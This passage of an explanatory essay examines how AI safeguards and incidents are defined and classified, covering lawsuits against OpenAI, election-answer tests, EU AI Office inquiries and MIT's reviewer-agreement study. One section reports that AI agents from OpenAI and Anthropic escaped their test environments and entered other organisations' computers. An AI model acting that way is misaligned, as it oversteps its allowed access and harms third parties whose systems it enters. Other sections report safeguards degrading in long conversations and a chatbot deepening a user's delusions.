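| Layer | Who raised it | What it implies |
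|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour that degrades | OpenAI, in its post | A technical weakness that the company was working on |
| Written guidelines for training | Adam's parents | A design decision by OpenAI |
| A classifier that underestimates danger | OpenAI, in its post | A threshold to adjust |
| The response to the classifier's flags | Adam's parents | A missing procedure or control |
| Terms of use | OpenAI, in its answer to the suit | At least partly the user's responsibility |

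OpenAI trained the model, built ChatGPT and ran the service, so identifying which technical layer failed could not move responsibility to another company, but it could still affect the legal claims. The parents allege both a defective design and a failure to warn. OpenAI's statement that it had "learned over time" about long conversations could help them argue that the company knew of a danger. The date it learned this would matter more than whether it called the training a safeguard. Only the argument about the terms of use would move responsibility from the company to the user.

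Other lawsuits against OpenAI use the word even less precisely. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises a complaint that blames "a lack of safeguards" for drawing a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions. That phrase suggests that OpenAI never installed the right protection, which is a different allegation from saying that its safeguards degraded. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a court accepts that argument, it may never consider how good the safeguards were.

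### Election answers in an app and through a developer interface

A company can have a safeguard in its own app that is missing when other firms use the same model. In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts tested five models with 26 questions that voters might ask. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that 51% of the 130 answers were inaccurate, as judged by a majority of the experts on each testing team. None of the models correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign hats at the polls.

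The testers had reached the models through developer interfaces, which software firms use to build products. Meta's spokesman called the results "meaningless" for that reason. He said Llama 2 was a model for developers, and Meta's own chatbot had mostly pointed to official sources when the company asked it the same questions. Meta's guide for developers made them responsible for assessing the risks of their applications.

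Anthropic announced a safeguard shortly after the test, a pop-up that sent people with election questions to a non-partisan voting site. It told Proof News that the pop-up would not appear through the developer interface, so a voter using another company's app built on the same Claude model could get a wrong answer without seeing the pop-up.

Anthropic's measures for the 2026 midterms are spread over more layers, as Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes.

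| Measure | Where it operates | Who would have to provide it in another firm's app |
|---|---|---|
| Training for balanced political answers | In the model | Anthropic |
| Instructions on political neutrality | System prompt of Claude.ai | The firm |
| Banner with a link to voting information | Claude.ai | The firm |
| Web search for recent facts | Wherever it is enabled | The firm, by switching it on |
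| Detection of election abuse | Classifiers and investigators | Mainly Anthropic |

A voter might get an outdated registration deadline from an app that another firm built on a model Anthropic trained. The firm chose whether to add a banner and web search, so naming the layer that failed does move part of the responsibility from developer to integrator. How much depends on what Anthropic told the firm and whether the missing measure would have helped. Testers could check the second point by asking the model the same questions in the firm's app and in Anthropic's own. If the error rates were similar, the missing measures probably wouldn't explain the errors.

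Even a comparison could mislead if it measured the wrong thing. Meta's reply was about how often its chatbot directed people to official sources, but the experts had rated accuracy, and a chatbot can link to the right office while giving the wrong date. Anthropic's April test had a similar limit. It used 600 prompts, half of them harmful, to check whether Claude followed the election rules in its usage policy by helping with legitimate requests and declining harmful ones. The two models tested responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time, but the test did not measure whether they knew facts such as the deadline in Nevada.

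Anthropic doesn't use "safeguards" consistently in these posts either. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes the company's April update on election safeguards as covering political bias, misuse and voting information, which would include the training for balance, but the update itself refers to "safeguards and training" as two things. After the vote, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported under one heading that Anthropic's safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. Its figures on election use are for Claude.ai, where more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, so they don't show what voters saw in other companies' products.

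Most answers in such tests would not count as incidents. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error. The OECD might class it as a hazard if it could plausibly stop people from voting. It would probably be entered in the database as an incident only if someone missed a deadline because of the chatbot. Even then, that voter might never learn why the app had no banner.

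### The EU's inquiries into escaped agents

How an event is classified can also decide a developer's duties. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was questioning both companies.

The Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not call the events "serious incidents" in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes.

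Calling an event a "serious incident" would matter because developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition requires a serious result, such as major harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, so an intrusion that did little damage might not qualify. But the code of practice, which both companies signed, expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days for an initial report. The same disclosure could therefore be either voluntary or a late mandatory report, depending on how the term is read.

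Whether the Act applies at all must be settled before that classification. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these events. A company could argue that its agent was part of a laboratory test. The AI Office could reply that the test stopped being confined to the laboratory when the agent entered someone else's system, or that the model was already on sale.

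In early December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If they begin, the Commission will probably have to take a position on the research exemption. California's definition would be harder to meet because, unless the intrusion caused injury or a catastrophe, the state would have to show that a model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

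### Whether reviewers classify the same incident alike

Even with good definitions, two people can read the same report and classify it differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the source reports for ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They could consult only those reports and a shared set of written criteria.

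The reviewers classified each incident under five taxonomies: severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, domain of risk and subdomain. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm but gave only one rating for risk level, so there were 100 pairs of severity ratings and ten pairs of risk-level ratings.

The study measured agreement on these two scales with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa. Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, but here a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its distance on the scale. If one reviewer rates a harm 1 and the other 4, that weighs nine times as much as ratings of 1 and 2. With *D* as the average weighted disagreement and *D*ₑ as the average expected by chance,

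weighted kappa = 1 − *D* / *D*ₑ.

Agreement between reviewers was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level, which by a common convention are "fair" and "moderate". MIT suggests that the reviewers' different experience, incomplete reports and the need for judgement all contributed to the disagreement. There were only ten incidents, so on a scale with one rating per incident, a single changed answer shifts the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points.

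The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for every rating. Because the tracker uses a language model to classify the whole database, the team compared the ratings of eight models with these labels. On the EU risk level, four of the eight did worse than chance at first. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five taxonomies. But the team had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones.

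Clearer definitions thus seem to help a model apply a category, and might help people too. The CSET taxonomy has long used a similar check. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classified every incident independently before others reviewed the results.

MIT's causal taxonomy covers whether the harm was intentional and at what stage of the system's life it arose, but not which safeguard failed. The study therefore doesn't measure how often two reviewers would name the same safeguard. Reviewers would probably find it harder to identify the failed safeguard than to rate severity, since a news story about the clinic would describe the child's injury but might not mention whether the software firm had switched on a dose checker.
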